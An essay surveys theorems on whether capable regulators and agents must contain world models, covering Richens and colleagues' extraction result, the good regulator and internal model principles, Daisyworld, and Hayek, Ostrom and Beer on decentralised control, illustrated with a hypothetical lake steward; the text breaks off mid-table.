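Nayebi's steward knows which bet it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops this assumption too, and examines what an agent has to store when it sees only its own history and nobody tells it which task or environment it is in. The steward of a real lake would often be in this position, because nobody would tell it when a new pesticide came into use upstream.

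### Reading a world model out of a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved the strongest of these results in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They showed that anyone who can question a sufficiently capable agent can work out the probabilities of its environment from the answers. Capability is measured by how well the agent achieves goals. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each to be reached now, at the next step or eventually, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a steward might have to either restock the lake and then clear the water, or find an engineer to mend the pumps. The depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

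Theorem 1 gives the accuracy of the recovered model. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and let P̂ be the estimate that the examiner derives from the agent's policy. Then for any depth greater than one,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two predictions. Suppose the examiner wants to know how often closing the sluice after a wet spring leads to an algal bloom, and the true probability is 0.3. The examiner sets a goal that the steward can meet in either of two ways. It can switch the pumps on, then close the sluice after each of fifty wet springs and get at most *k* blooms. Or it can leave the pumps off, then do the same and get more than *k* blooms. The pumps only show which alternative the steward has chosen.

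With a probability of 0.3, the middle of the distribution is 15 blooms in 50 attempts. A perfect steward leaves the pumps off when *k* is below 15 and switches them on when it is 15 or above. The examiner raises *k* from zero, notes where the first action changes, and divides 15 by 50 to get 0.3. The examiner needs only the first action, not all fifty attempts. A steward with a failure rate above zero may switch a little too early or too late, so the bound includes δ.

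Each attempt contributes two sub-goals, and the signal adds one more, so fifty attempts make a goal of depth 101. For a failure rate of 0.1, the bound gives these largest possible errors:

| True probability | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

Even modest success at very long sequences of goals requires accurate knowledge of the environment. For example, an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate would be subject to the same limits as in the middle column if it kept up that level to a depth of 901.

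Theorem 2 covers agents at the other extreme, which pursue only outcomes at the next step. Even if such an agent is perfect, we can learn nothing about the probabilities from its policy. It has to know which action is best for each immediate target, but not how likely that action is to succeed. For example, pumps may be the best way to raise tomorrow's oxygen level whether they work nine times in ten or once in ten, and a steward can choose them without knowing which. So a steward that decided everything one day ahead might need no world model, while one that had to restore a fish stock over ten years, in stages that depend on one another, would probably need one.

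Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents at each of several amounts of training, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and queried them about goals of depth 10 to 600. For the agents with the most training, the mean error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, and levelled off at 0.031 from depth 200. For those with the least training, the mean error was still 0.155 at depth 600. The agents failed completely at some goals, so Theorem 1 gave no guarantee for them, but the procedure worked for the better-trained agents because their average failure rate was low. Nayebi has since proved a version of the theorem that requires only a low average failure rate.

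These errors are larger than they look. If the average covers all twenty possible next states, as the paper describes, the mean probability is 0.05, so an examiner who estimated every probability as zero would have a mean error of 0.05. Only agents trained for at least 4,000 steps gave a smaller error. The agents also contained an explicit model, which they had learned from their random steps and used for planning. The experiment therefore shows that questioning can recover an existing model, but it is no evidence that an agent built without one will form one. Richens and colleagues do cite other studies in which networks appear to have done so.

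The result also limits what training can achieve. If the lake is too open or too unpredictable for anyone to learn how it works, no steward of any design can reliably achieve long sequences of goals there. People could also use the procedure to supervise a steward. They might extract its model, check its plans against that model, and find out what it expects to happen to the households. This would be most useful if the steward understood the lake better than its supervisors did, but that is also when it could most easily use the same model for other ends.

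### Whether the theorem covers a steward

Theorem 1 applies to agents that can pursue a whole family of goals about reaching states in a certain order. A steward's main task, keeping the lake inside the good set indefinitely, is not in that family. The proof needs only a few of these goals for each probability, but they are strange ones, like the bets on fifty wet springs, and a steward that only held four variables within limits might never have learned to achieve them. The theorem becomes more relevant as people ask more of the steward. If the birdwatcher and the fishing co-operative renegotiate the limits every few years, or the council wants the lake restored after a spill, the steward needs something close to the general competence that the theorem assumes.

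The result of Virgo and colleagues does cover the main task. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates it, an outside observer can interpret any agent that regulates successfully as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from what it senses. This conclusion is weaker than Theorem 1's, because the beliefs may exist only in the observer's interpretation. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) treats the world and the regulator as two computer programs. Its main claim is that if regulation keeps the world's output simple, like the flat record of Ashby's better water-bath, the two programs must have information in common.

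### Knowledge of causes

An agent may pursue many goals well in one unchanging environment without knowing what causes what. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the result to sequential decisions.

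On the lake, murky water and carp go together. The carp may be stirring up the mud, or they may be thriving because something else has made the water murky. As long as conditions stay the same, a steward can predict one from the other without knowing which explanation is right. But a new disease that kills the carp will clear the water only if the carp were stirring up the mud, and the steward has to know whether to expect that before it decides what to do with the sluice. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, because the probabilities of moving from one state to the next do not generally show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

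Stewardship involves many such changes, from new farming methods to a warmer climate, so the 2024 result may be the more relevant of the two. But it applies only to agents that do well under a wide range of changes, and a steward that has coped with twenty ordinary years has not shown that it can do this.

Nayebi points out that even a complete table of the effects of actions does not generally settle what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. A steward might know that blooms follow 30% of closed sluices and 10% of open ones, and still be unable to say whether last July's bloom would have occurred anyway. This would matter if the households claimed compensation.

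### Rare collapses and extinction

The last row of the table is the most important for a steward. If a policy carries a 1% chance each year that the fish stock collapses, the chance of a collapse over fifty years is about 39%. At depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound allows an error of 0.015, which is more than the annual probability of 0.01, so an estimate of zero would be within the bound.

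The examiner's procedure would produce that estimate. In fifty attempts with a 1% chance of collapse each, the probability of no collapses is about 61%. A perfect steward would therefore choose "at most *k*" for every *k* from zero upwards, and the examiner would record an estimate of zero. A steward that believed a collapse to be impossible would give the same answers. So Theorem 1 does not guarantee that a capable agent knows about rare collapses, but it does not show that the agent is ignorant of them either, because the steward may know the probability precisely without its answers revealing it.

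Deeper goals would reduce the error in theory. To bring the largest error down to half of the 1% probability, the examiner would need goals of depth 881, which means 440 attempts and an average of more than four collapses. After each collapse, the steward would have to return the lake to its earlier state and try again. Theorem 1 assumes this is possible because every state in its environments can be reached from every other, which excludes extinction. If the lake has a species of trout found nowhere else and the last one dies, no sequence of actions can bring the species back, and the theorem no longer applies to the lake.

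The same assumption weakens one of the paper's suggestions. Richens and colleagues propose that animals may have acquired world models because a failed attempt could kill them, so they had to succeed the first time. This is plausible and agrees with the case for cause-controlled regulation, but the theorem does not cover environments in which death is final.

The proof of Theorem 1 also requires that the agent observes everything and that the environment's probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the first requirement and allows agents to choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. An agent with a failure rate of one half could toss a coin to decide between every pair of alternatives, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that goals with only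 two alternative sequences are enough to recover the probabilities. The result still assumes that the probabilities are fixed and that every state can be reached from every other.

The extension to partial observation depends on the wording of the goals. Cifuentes states them in terms of the true states of the environment, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying environment at all. A steward told to keep an oxygen meter's reading above five milligrams per litre might therefore learn a good deal about the meter but little about the lake. Cifuentes adds that his proof relies on goals without deadlines, and that penalising delay might make the result false.

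Nayebi's bets are better suited to irreversible harm. His definition of a partly observed environment does not require that the agent can return to where it started, and a bet on whether the stock will collapse within five years needs no repetition. But a yes-or-no bet cannot distinguish a 1% risk from no risk, since the right answer is "no" in both cases. In his third theorem, the agent therefore chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeats this for lotteries with different chances. With a hundred lotteries, at 0.5%, 1.5% and so on up to 99.5%, a perfect agent's answers fix each probability to within half a percentage point.

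Real agents are less informative. Even if the average regret over these choices is one part in ten thousand, the theorem allows a typical (root-mean-square) error of 1.5 percentage points, which is again larger than the risk. An examiner could get a more precise estimate by concentrating the lotteries at the low end of the scale, but would first have to suspect that a collapse was possible. As Nayebi remarks, no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions that its goals never test. A steward trained and examined only on ordinary summers could therefore score well for years without learning anything about the mud.

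## The view that good regulation can do with little or no model

A steward that scores well for years without learning anything about the mud is worrying if the mud matters, but its success also suggests that regulation often needs less knowledge than Conant and Ashby supposed. Sceptics argue that the theorem proves too little to support the title of the 1970 paper, and that many regulators work well with no evident model.

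### What the 1970 theorem leaves unproved

In their abstract, Conant and Ashby claimed that the regulator "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated", which would mean a one-to-one match. Their proof gives only a rule that assigns one response to each state, and the rule may assign the same response to every state. Suppose the council builds a stone sill in the lake's outlet, so that a half-open sluice suits every spring:

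| Spring | Closed | Half open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | clear | clear | brown |
| Average | green | clear | clear |
| Very wet | green | clear | clear |

A steward that always leaves the sluice half open now gets clear water every year. The entropy of the outcomes is zero and the steward never acts at random, so it meets both of Conant and Ashby's conditions, and its fixed response counts as a model of the spring. A sluice rusted half open would also count, although nobody could learn anything about the rain from it. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* gives the example of a golfer on ground sloped so that every putt ends up in the hole. The simplest regulator holds the putter at one angle, say 63 degrees, which has nothing to do with where the hole is.

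Thobani also questions Conant and Ashby's claim that a regulator is simpler if its responses contain no randomness, since a precise mechanism may be harder to build than a slightly noisy one. Without that claim, their proof shows only that if a good regulator exists, some equally good regulator follows a fixed rule.

Other readers had trouble identifying the theorem. The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that he got stuck on the paper because it uses basic notation in unusual ways and doesn't clearly state its hypotheses or conclusion. Wentworth, in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, called its title and summary perhaps the "most misleading" he had ever seen on a mathematical paper. People who make a model usually have to reconstruct a system from partial information, but Conant and Ashby's regulator receives the system's state directly, so a regulator that merely repeated that state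 would qualify as a model. Richens and colleagues also consider the 1970 result too weak to show that agents need world models.

According to *Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), a "model" in Conant and Ashby's theorem is not much different from what model-free methods in reinforcement learning already learn. These methods use rewards to learn which action works best in each state, without learning to predict what comes next.

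In *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Alfred Harwood says he thinks the theorem is a neat result about entropy that has little to do with models. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, he extended it to regulators that see only part of their environment and to outcomes that involve chance. The simplest optimal regulator in this setting behaves as if it had worked out the probability of each state and acted on those probabilities alone. Harwood points out that this describes the regulator's behaviour, not its internal structure. A regulator that looked up the sluice setting for each reading in a printed table would behave the same way if somebody had done the calculations beforehand.

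Conant and Ashby's criterion can favour giving up, because entropy doesn't measure whether outcomes are good. A lake that is clear in four years out of five and green in the fifth has an entropy of 0.72 bits, while one that is always green has an entropy of zero. A comment on Wentworth's post makes this objection with the example of a city whose regulator does nothing and lets the streets fill with rubbish. Wentworth's own versions of the theorem avoid the problem because their regulators maximise expected utility.

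### A thermostat that never sees the weather

Conant and Ashby's regulator senses the state of the system and then acts. In the discussion of Harwood's explainer, Richard Kennaway objected that a thermostat doesn't work like this. It senses the temperature of the room, which is the outcome, but not the weather that disturbs that temperature. He concluded that the theorem excludes every control system that senses the variable it controls, which in his view means every control system.

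Harwood replied that he meant a single step in the thermostat's operation. The present temperature is the state of the system, the thermostat responds to it, and the temperature a moment later is the outcome. A series of these steps makes up the feedback loop. Kennaway answered that a room thermostat has no time steps, and that dividing the loop into steps only obscures the fact that temperature and heating affect each other. He also argued that even precise temperature control needs no model of the surroundings. The methods he found for tuning precision controllers inject test signals and adjust the settings according to the resulting temperatures.

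Harwood's version is coherent, but it keeps very little of the original claim, because the whole "model" is now the thermostat's rule for switching the heating on and off. The 1970 theorem still doesn't apply, since it doesn't allow for chance, and weather that arrives during a step affects the outcome without the thermostat detecting it. Harwood's extension can apply. Wentworth acknowledged that the theorem's content is trivial for feedback control. When a commenter on the extension asked for a practical example, Harwood replied that the extension was a toy model and that he was interested in the theory of agents, not in better thermostats.

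Another participant imagined heating a house without an indoor thermometer, using outdoor readings and a good model. Someone replied that the model would have to include the conductivity of the walls, the power of the heater, the temperature of the adjoining rooms, and the heat given off by people and pets. An indoor thermometer measures the combined effect of all these.

### A steam engine, a robot and a planet of daisies

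Many philosophers know the case against models from a steam engine. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), Tim van Gelder described the governor that James Watt fitted to his engines in the 1780s. A vertical spindle turns with the engine's flywheel and carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. At a steady speed, the arms hang at an angle θ from the vertical, where

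cos θ = *g* / (*l*ω²).

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of the arms, and ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second. With arms 30 centimetres long, the angle is 34° at 60 turns a minute and 47° at 66.

Van Gelder compared this device with an imaginary computer that repeatedly measures the engine's speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. Watt's governor has no such sequence of steps. The engine's speed and the angle of the governor's arms continuously affect each other, and van Gelder argued that this relationship is too close for the angle to represent the speed. The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed, because it carries information about the speed and the valve depends on that information. Whoever is right, the governor contains no forecast of the load or the steam pressure.

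Rodney Brooks built robots in a similar spirit at MIT, and argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that a robot does better to use the world as its own model. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, collected drink cans from people's offices. Its arm began to move when the wheels stopped, without any message that the robot had reached a can. The hand closed when something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers, so it could also take a can that somebody held out. This approach works when the sensors can detect everything that matters, but they can't detect the phosphorus in the mud unless somebody takes a core.

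Daisyworld is an imaginary planet with no regulator. Andrew Watson and James Lovelock devised it in 1983 to show that living things could stabilise a climate without foresight or planning. Its sun slowly grows brighter, and its only inhabitants are black and white daisies. Black daisies reflect 25% of the sunlight that reaches them, bare ground 50% and white daisies 75%. Both kinds grow best at 22.5 °C and cannot grow below 5 °C or above 40 °C.

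While the sun is dim, black daisies grow better because they absorb more light and are warmer than the ground around them. As they spread, the whole planet absorbs more light and warms until white daisies can grow too. When the sun becomes brighter, the black daisies overheat while the white ones stay cooler, so the white ones gradually replace them. The planet then reflects more light, which counteracts the brighter sun.

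The effect is stronger than one might expect. If both kinds are to survive together, they must grow equally fast, or one would crowd out the other. In a simplified version of Watson and Lovelock's equations, black patches are always 10 °C warmer than white ones. Equal growth therefore requires 27.5 °C on the black patches and 17.5 °C on the white ones, five degrees either side of the optimum. As the sun brightens, these two temperatures stay the same and only the areas change. With Watson and Lovelock's figures for growth, death and sunlight, this gives:

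| Sunlight (standard = 1) | Black daisies | White daisies | Temperature with daisies | Temperature of a bare planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 67% | 0% | 26 °C | 5 °C |
| 1.00 | 27% | 40% | 22 °C | 27 °C |
| 1.20 | 10% | 58% | 20 °C | 41 °C |
| 1.36 | 0% | 67% | 19 °C | 51 °C |

The planet cools by seven degrees while its sun becomes almost twice as bright. No daisy has a target for the planet's temperature or any information about the sun's future.

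Ashby's law still applies to Daisyworld. Once white daisies have replaced all the black ones, the planet has almost no response left to a brighter sun, and it begins to warm. At about 1.56 times the standard sunlight, the white daisies die out and the temperature jumps from roughly 31 °C to 62 °C. A few seeds on the hot, bare ground could not spread again until sunlight fell to about 1.22 times the standard.

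The regulation also depends on the lucky coincidence that what helps a daisy steadies the planet's temperature. If dark daisies had been the ones that tolerated heat, their spread would have made a warm planet even hotter. Plants in the lake can also help or harm it. Reeds grow faster when there is more phosphorus and take some of it out of the water. Algae also grow faster, but they use up the oxygen when they rot. Someone who wanted the lake to regulate itself would have to know which plants to encourage.

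### The internal model principle

The best reply to the sceptics starts from a flaw in Watt's governor. When the engine drives a heavier load, the valve must stay open wider, so the arms must hang lower. But they hang lower only when the engine turns more slowly. The engine therefore runs a little below its old speed for as long as the extra load lasts.

In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the internal model principle, which concerns regulators that leave no such error. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) summarise its central claim in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*. Under suitable assumptions, a controller that can regulate against a class of outside influences contains a model of whatever produces them, and can use that model to generate signals that counteract them.

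The lake's air pumps can show what such a model looks like. Suppose rotting algae remove 2 milligrams of oxygen per litre from the deep water, and that without pumping the oxygen stays exactly this far below the steward's target every day. Measure the pump setting by the amount of oxygen it restores. A proportional rule sets the pumps to restore half of yesterday's shortfall. An integral rule takes yesterday's setting and adds half of yesterday's shortfall to it, so the setting is a running total of past errors. Both start with the pumps off:

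| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall, proportional rule | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| Shortfall, integral rule | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Pump setting, integral rule | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 |

Under the proportional rule, the shortfall settles at 1⅓ rather than zero, because the pumps run only when there is a shortfall. Under the integral rule, the shortfall shrinks towards zero as the pump setting approaches 2, the amount the algae remove. The pumps can then stay at that setting with no shortfall.

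The integral rule works because it behaves like the disturbance. If *d* is the daily loss of oxygen and *u* is the pump setting, then a constant loss obeys

*d*(tomorrow) = *d*(today),

and once the shortfall is zero, the integral rule reduces to

*u*(tomorrow) = *u*(today).

The two equations are the same, and the two numbers have also become equal. This is the copy the principle requires. Most industrial controllers include an integral term, so they contain a model of a constant disturbance even if their designers never thought of the term as a model.

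The controller needs a different copy for a different kind of disturbance. If the loss grew by 0.1 milligrams a day, the integral rule would always lag behind by 0.2, and the controller would need a second running total to follow the growth. Algae produce oxygen by day and use it at night. To cancel this cycle exactly, a controller would need an oscillator with the same period.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* lists the assumptions of the classical principle. The system must be linear, meaning the effects of different influences add up, and must not change over time. The disturbances must come from a linear source that runs by itself, unaffected by the controller. One fixed controller must be able to stabilise the system and remove the error completely in the long run, even if the system differs slightly from its design. For nonlinear systems, the known results need further conditions and often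 hold only near a particular state.

The lake meets few of these assumptions. Its biology is nonlinear, no simple source generates its weather, and its good set allows some variation. An on-off thermostat has no integral term, and the room's occupants accept a temperature that drifts between two limits. The principle also requires less knowledge than the word "model" suggests, since the copy describes the source of the disturbance and not the system under control. The integral rule contains no biology, and its designer had to know only that the pumps add oxygen and roughly how strongly.

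Wonham later proved a more general version that doesn't require linearity. As Thobani explains, it assumes perfect regulation and a controller that runs by itself whenever there is no error. It also assumes that the source of disturbances determines the states of the controller and the system, and that the controller's history is enough to work out the source's starting state. It follows that different states of the source correspond to different states of the controller. In the discussion of *The Internal Model Principle*, another explainer by Harwood, a reader suggested that this comes close to assuming the conclusion. Harwood largely agreed, but noted that the principle also includes the claim that real controllers meet the assumptions when they are working properly.

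Thobani's counterexample is the suspension spring on a bicycle. The spring has a different length for each height of the ground under the front wheel, and on level ground its length stays the same without further input. It therefore meets the principle's criteria for a model of the terrain, although few people would call it one. Thobani would require a model to make predictions that represent something in the system and help guide action. The integral rule barely passes this test, since its only prediction is that tomorrow's loss will equal today's.

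### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo and colleagues reply to the sceptics by redefining what it means to have a model. They use a belief map in place of a mapping from the system to the regulator's responses. For each internal state of the regulator, the belief map lists the states that the environment might be in. Their result covers every regulator that has a regulating set, and it requires neither perfect information nor the simplest possible regulator.

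A pump switch shows how the map works. Suppose the acceptable oxygen levels in the deep water are 5, 6, 7 and 8 milligrams per litre. The level falls by one each day with the pump off and rises by one with it on. The switch senses only whether the new level is low (5), high (8) or in between. It turns the pump on at a low reading, turns it off at a high one, and otherwise does nothing. The oxygen always stays within the limits if it starts at 6, 7 or 8 with the pump off, or at 5, 6 or 7 with the pump on. These six combinations of oxygen level and pump state form a regulating set.

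The belief map takes its lists from this set. For "off" the list is 6, 7 and 8, and for "on" it is 5, 6 and 7. When the pump is off, an observer who knows only that the level is 6, 7 or 8 would expect it to fall to 5, 6 or 7. A low reading would then show that it is 5. The low reading turns the pump on, and the list for "on" includes 5. This list is less specific than the observer's conclusion, but Virgo and colleagues allow beliefs to lose information as long as they never exclude a state that the evidence leaves open.

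The proof shows that any good regulator can be interpreted as having a model of its environment and acting to meet its goal. A regulator and its environment never leave the regulating set if every environment state the regulator "believes" possible leads to one it "believes" possible at the next step. That is exactly the condition for the beliefs to update consistently. A second map lists the environment states that count as good for each state of the regulator. Since the regulating set lies inside the good set, every environment state the regulator "believes" possible is also good.

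For some regulators, this model is trivial. A doorstop has only one state and senses nothing, so its belief map has a single list that never changes. The belief attributed to it is that the world is in the regulating set and will remain there. The rusted sluice behind the stone sill is also a doorstop in this sense. A detective questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, so the beliefs that the theorem attributes to the detective change with each clue and should reflect real knowledge of the case. Most regulators fall between the two. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers of regulators might as well begin with a model.

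Sceptics can accept this theorem and keep most of their view. The observer chooses where the regulator ends, what its goal is and which regulating set to use, and different choices can give the same pump switch different beliefs. None of these beliefs would help the lake's supervisors predict what will happen to the fish next year. The switch doesn't track algae or phosphorus, and if algae doubled the daily fall in oxygen, the oxygen level could drop from 6 to 4 before the switch responded.

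### Information that a regulator shares with its world

Giulio Ruffini's *The Algorithmic Regulator* instead measures how much a regulator and its world have in common. It treats each as a program, and the two programs exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. The complexity of a record is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, so a thousand identical readings have low complexity and a thousand random ones have high complexity. The gap Δ is the complexity of the world's record with the regulator switched off, minus its complexity with the regulator on. The shared information *M* is the number of bits saved by describing the world and the regulator together instead of separately.

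The main theorem starts from a prior probability that halves with every extra bit in a program's description. After someone has seen the regulated record, the probability of any particular world and regulator is at most

*C* × 2^(*M* − Δ),

where *C* is a constant. If the gap is 20 bits and the two programs share only 5, for example, the limit is *C*/32,768. The theorem needs no assumption about linearity or perfect regulation, but it does assume that the world and regulator together form a closed, deterministic system. Nobody can compute the shortest description exactly, so in practice the paper suggests using compression software to estimate it.

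Ruffini takes the result to mean that successful regulation makes a shared model likely. The rusted sluice casts doubt on this. Suppose "off" means the sluice stays closed, and the springs come in random order. Over fifty years, the closed sluice would produce an irregular record of clear and green water with about 46 bits of complexity, while the half-open sluice would produce fifty clear years. The difference in complexity is large, but a fixed setting takes only a few bits to describe, so it can share no more than a few bits of information with the lake.

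The theorem correctly gives each particular combination of lake and rusted sluice a tiny probability, mainly because each includes one exact sequence of springs out of a great many possible ones. The combinations together may still be quite likely. The paper also claims that regulators with little shared information are unlikely in total, but that doesn't follow from a limit on the probability of each combination, and the rusted sluice appears to be a counterexample. A large gap shows that the regulator makes a difference, but it is weaker evidence that the regulator contains a model.

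### When a simple rule is enough

A simple rule can regulate part of the lake if the rule's effects show up quickly. Suppose the integral rule for the pumps used readings that were four days old instead of one day old. It would keep increasing the pump setting after the shortfall had gone, and by the ninth day the oxygen would be 2.5 milligrams above the target. The rule would then cut the setting for too long. By the fifteenth day the pumps would be off and the full shortfall would be back, and the oxygen would keep swinging. Adding a quarter of the shortfall each time instead of half would stop the swings, but the lake would take longer to recover. A steward that could predict the effects of its earlier settings could avoid the swings without slowing the recovery.

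Mistakes must also be reversible, as a day of slightly low oxygen is. Setting catch quotas too high can do lasting damage if the fish stock can collapse as suddenly as the white daisies did and stay low even after fishing stops. An early alarm would then help only if someone knew at what point the stock would collapse.

Finally, the disturbances must resemble those the rule's designers planned for. The half-open sluice works without a model because the engineers who built the sill knew how the outlet behaved in dry, average and very wet springs. Their knowledge made the steward's unnecessary, but only for those three kinds of spring. If the climate brought wetter springs than any in their table, the fixed sluice might fail, and a steward that knew only the rule would not know what to try next.

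In an ordinary summer, the air pumps meet all these conditions, so a steward could let a few lines of code control them. None of the conditions holds for the phosphorus in the mud, and if a lake has never released a large store of it, there is no past episode from which to derive a rule.

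## The view that no single steward can hold enough variety

Several economists, political scientists and cyberneticians have argued that a large living or social system stays healthy only if its parts do most of the regulating themselves, because no central regulator, however able its staff, can learn enough about every part and respond in time. A steward with one lake can take a core of its mud, but a ministry with a thousand lakes would have to learn about the mud, the farms and the fishing households around every one.

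### Knowledge that never reaches the centre

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known case against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Different people hold scattered and often contradictory pieces of the facts about resources, techniques and preferences. If one mind had all these facts, he wrote, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic. Because nobody does, Hayek asked whether it is easier to bring everyone's knowledge to a central authority or to give individuals the few extra facts they need to fit their plans together.

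He conceded that a body of experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, but they would lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who makes a living from half-empty cargo steamers and someone who knows of a machine that stands idle part of the day. On the lake, an example might be a fisherman who knows which bay the perch are in this morning and whose boat is free.

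Hayek thought this kind of knowledge could not reach a central authority as statistics, because statisticians have to combine things that differ in place and quality. Suppose the lake's northern and southern basins each yield 20 tonnes of fish one year, then 30 and 10 tonnes the next. The total is 40 tonnes both years, so a steward who sees only the total will not notice that the southern basin's catch has halved. Hayek added that totals look steady largely because people keep adjusting to small changes, as when one supplier steps in for another who has failed to deliver. A planner who sees only the steady totals may conclude that few adjustments are necessary.

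People on the spot still need some information from elsewhere, and Hayek argued that prices supply it. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users everywhere economise without needing to know which happened. In cybernetic terms, a price is a drastic attenuation, because it reduces everything that affects the supply and demand for tin to one number.

Prices work less well for the lake. Nobody sells the oxygen in the deep water, so no price rises when it runs short. Perch have a price, but if it rises as they become scarce, each household has a reason to fish harder. Hayek's argument is a good reason to let the households decide about their own boats and nets, but it does not explain how they could protect a stock they all share.

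### Rules made at several levels

The political economist Elinor Ostrom wrote about shared resources in *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons*. Her husband and collaborator Vincent Ostrom had met Ashby at Stanford in 1955–56, and both Ostroms used the law of requisite variety in their work. She sometimes overstated the law as requiring governing institutions to have as much variety as the whole system they govern. Her main argument needs only the weaker claim that different places need different rules.

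Field studies found 27 types of rule about who may use a fishery, forest or irrigation system, and over 100 types about when, where and how people may use it and how much they may take. If each of the 27 can be in force or not, those types alone allow more than 134 million combinations. Nobody can work out the best combination in advance, so Ostrom regarded every rule change as an experiment that may fail.

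Ostrom imagined a coast with several fisheries, where one rule change in ten fails. If a single agency makes the rules, the whole coast has a 1 in 10 chance of failure. With three independent authorities, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. (She gives 1 in 100, which is correct for two authorities.) The average damage stays the same, but the chance that at least one authority fails rises to 27%. Having fewer total failures but more partial ones is better if fish from the healthy stretches can restock the damaged one, or if its managers can copy rules that worked next door.

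Ostrom did not want to leave everything to local users, and she listed more drawbacks of purely local control than advantages. Some groups never organise, some fall under the control of a local elite, and some exclude people unfairly. A group may lack scientific knowledge or be unable to stop outsiders from taking the fish it has spared. She favoured polycentric systems, in which citizens can set up several governing authorities at different scales, each with some independence. The political scientist McGinnis lists three features of such systems: several centres of authority, overlapping areas of responsibility, and a shared framework of law or norms.

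The Maine lobster fishery was one of her examples. To catch lobsters, a person had to join a "harbour gang", the group of fishermen who worked from one harbour, and could then set traps only in that gang's territory. The gangs made many of the day-to-day rules and usually punished intruders by secretly destroying their gear. State law protected the breeding stock by setting minimum and maximum sizes and banning the taking of lobsters with eggs, or with a V-shaped notch showing that they had once carried eggs. Neither the gangs nor the state limited the total catch.

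The state stepped in when a problem became too big for the gangs. In the late 1920s, when stocks were very low and people in many places were ignoring the rules, it threatened to close the fishery and backed local enforcement. Stocks had recovered by the late 1930s. Decades later, as the gang system was breaking down, the state divided the coast into zones whose elected councils could set trap limits and fishing days. The councils almost immediately formed an informal joint council to deal with larger problems.

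Ostrom reports that in the 1990s catches were growing, and the state needed only about six patrol officers on the water to police 6,800 lobstermen and all the other fisheries and to enforce the coastal environmental laws. The lobstermen did most of the monitoring themselves. Ostrom cites statistical evidence that the territories helped conserve the lobsters, although warmer water or fewer predators could also have raised the catches.

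In Ostrom's other fishing case, the salmon of Washington State, state and federal agencies used to manage the fish in groups of species and spent little time on the rivers where the salmon breed. In the mid-1970s, a court upheld some tribes' right, under old treaties, to half the fish passing through their usual fishing grounds. The state then had to share management with 21 tribes, which concentrated on particular stocks. Ostrom judged that the new system appeared to work much better. Under the old one, the agencies had lumped together fish that needed separate treatment, which is the mistake Hayek expected of planners.

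### Beer's viable system model

Stafford Beer came to the problem as a manager, having been production controller of a steelworks. In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) concluded from Ashby's law that managers who face more variety than they can match must attenuate what reaches them, amplify their own responses, or do both.

On the lake, the steward could attenuate by asking households to report only unusual catches, and might then receive one or two reports on most evenings instead of forty. It could amplify by issuing a rule that people apply themselves, such as "throw back any perch with eggs", which leads to a different decision for each fish. Beer contrasted a map reference, which picks out one place among a great many, with an order to cut all stocks by 10 per cent, which treats every stock alike. He also thought that democracies amplified too little. A choice between two candidates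 carries at most one bit, and according to shiftN's *Systems Library*, Beer told a lecture audience in 1973 that an occasional vote "is not a big enough variety amplifier".

Attenuation can filter out what matters most. A household that lands its usual weight of fish would report nothing, even if all the fish were old and no young ones were replacing them.

Beer also pointed out that extra variety in one place cannot make up for a shortage in another. Psychiatrists of his day had a great many names for mental illnesses but only a few treatments, so finer diagnosis did little for the patients.

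His viable system model describes how an organisation can spread regulation among its parts. Beer claimed that any system capable of independent existence has five subsystems:

| Subsystem | What it does | A possible version on the lake |
|---|---|---|
| One | carries out the main work | the crews and warden of each bay |
| Two | keeps the working units out of each other's way | a timetable for shared pumps |
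| Three | runs the whole from day to day | an office that divides the quota among the bays |
| Four | looks outwards and ahead | a group that follows farming plans and the climate |
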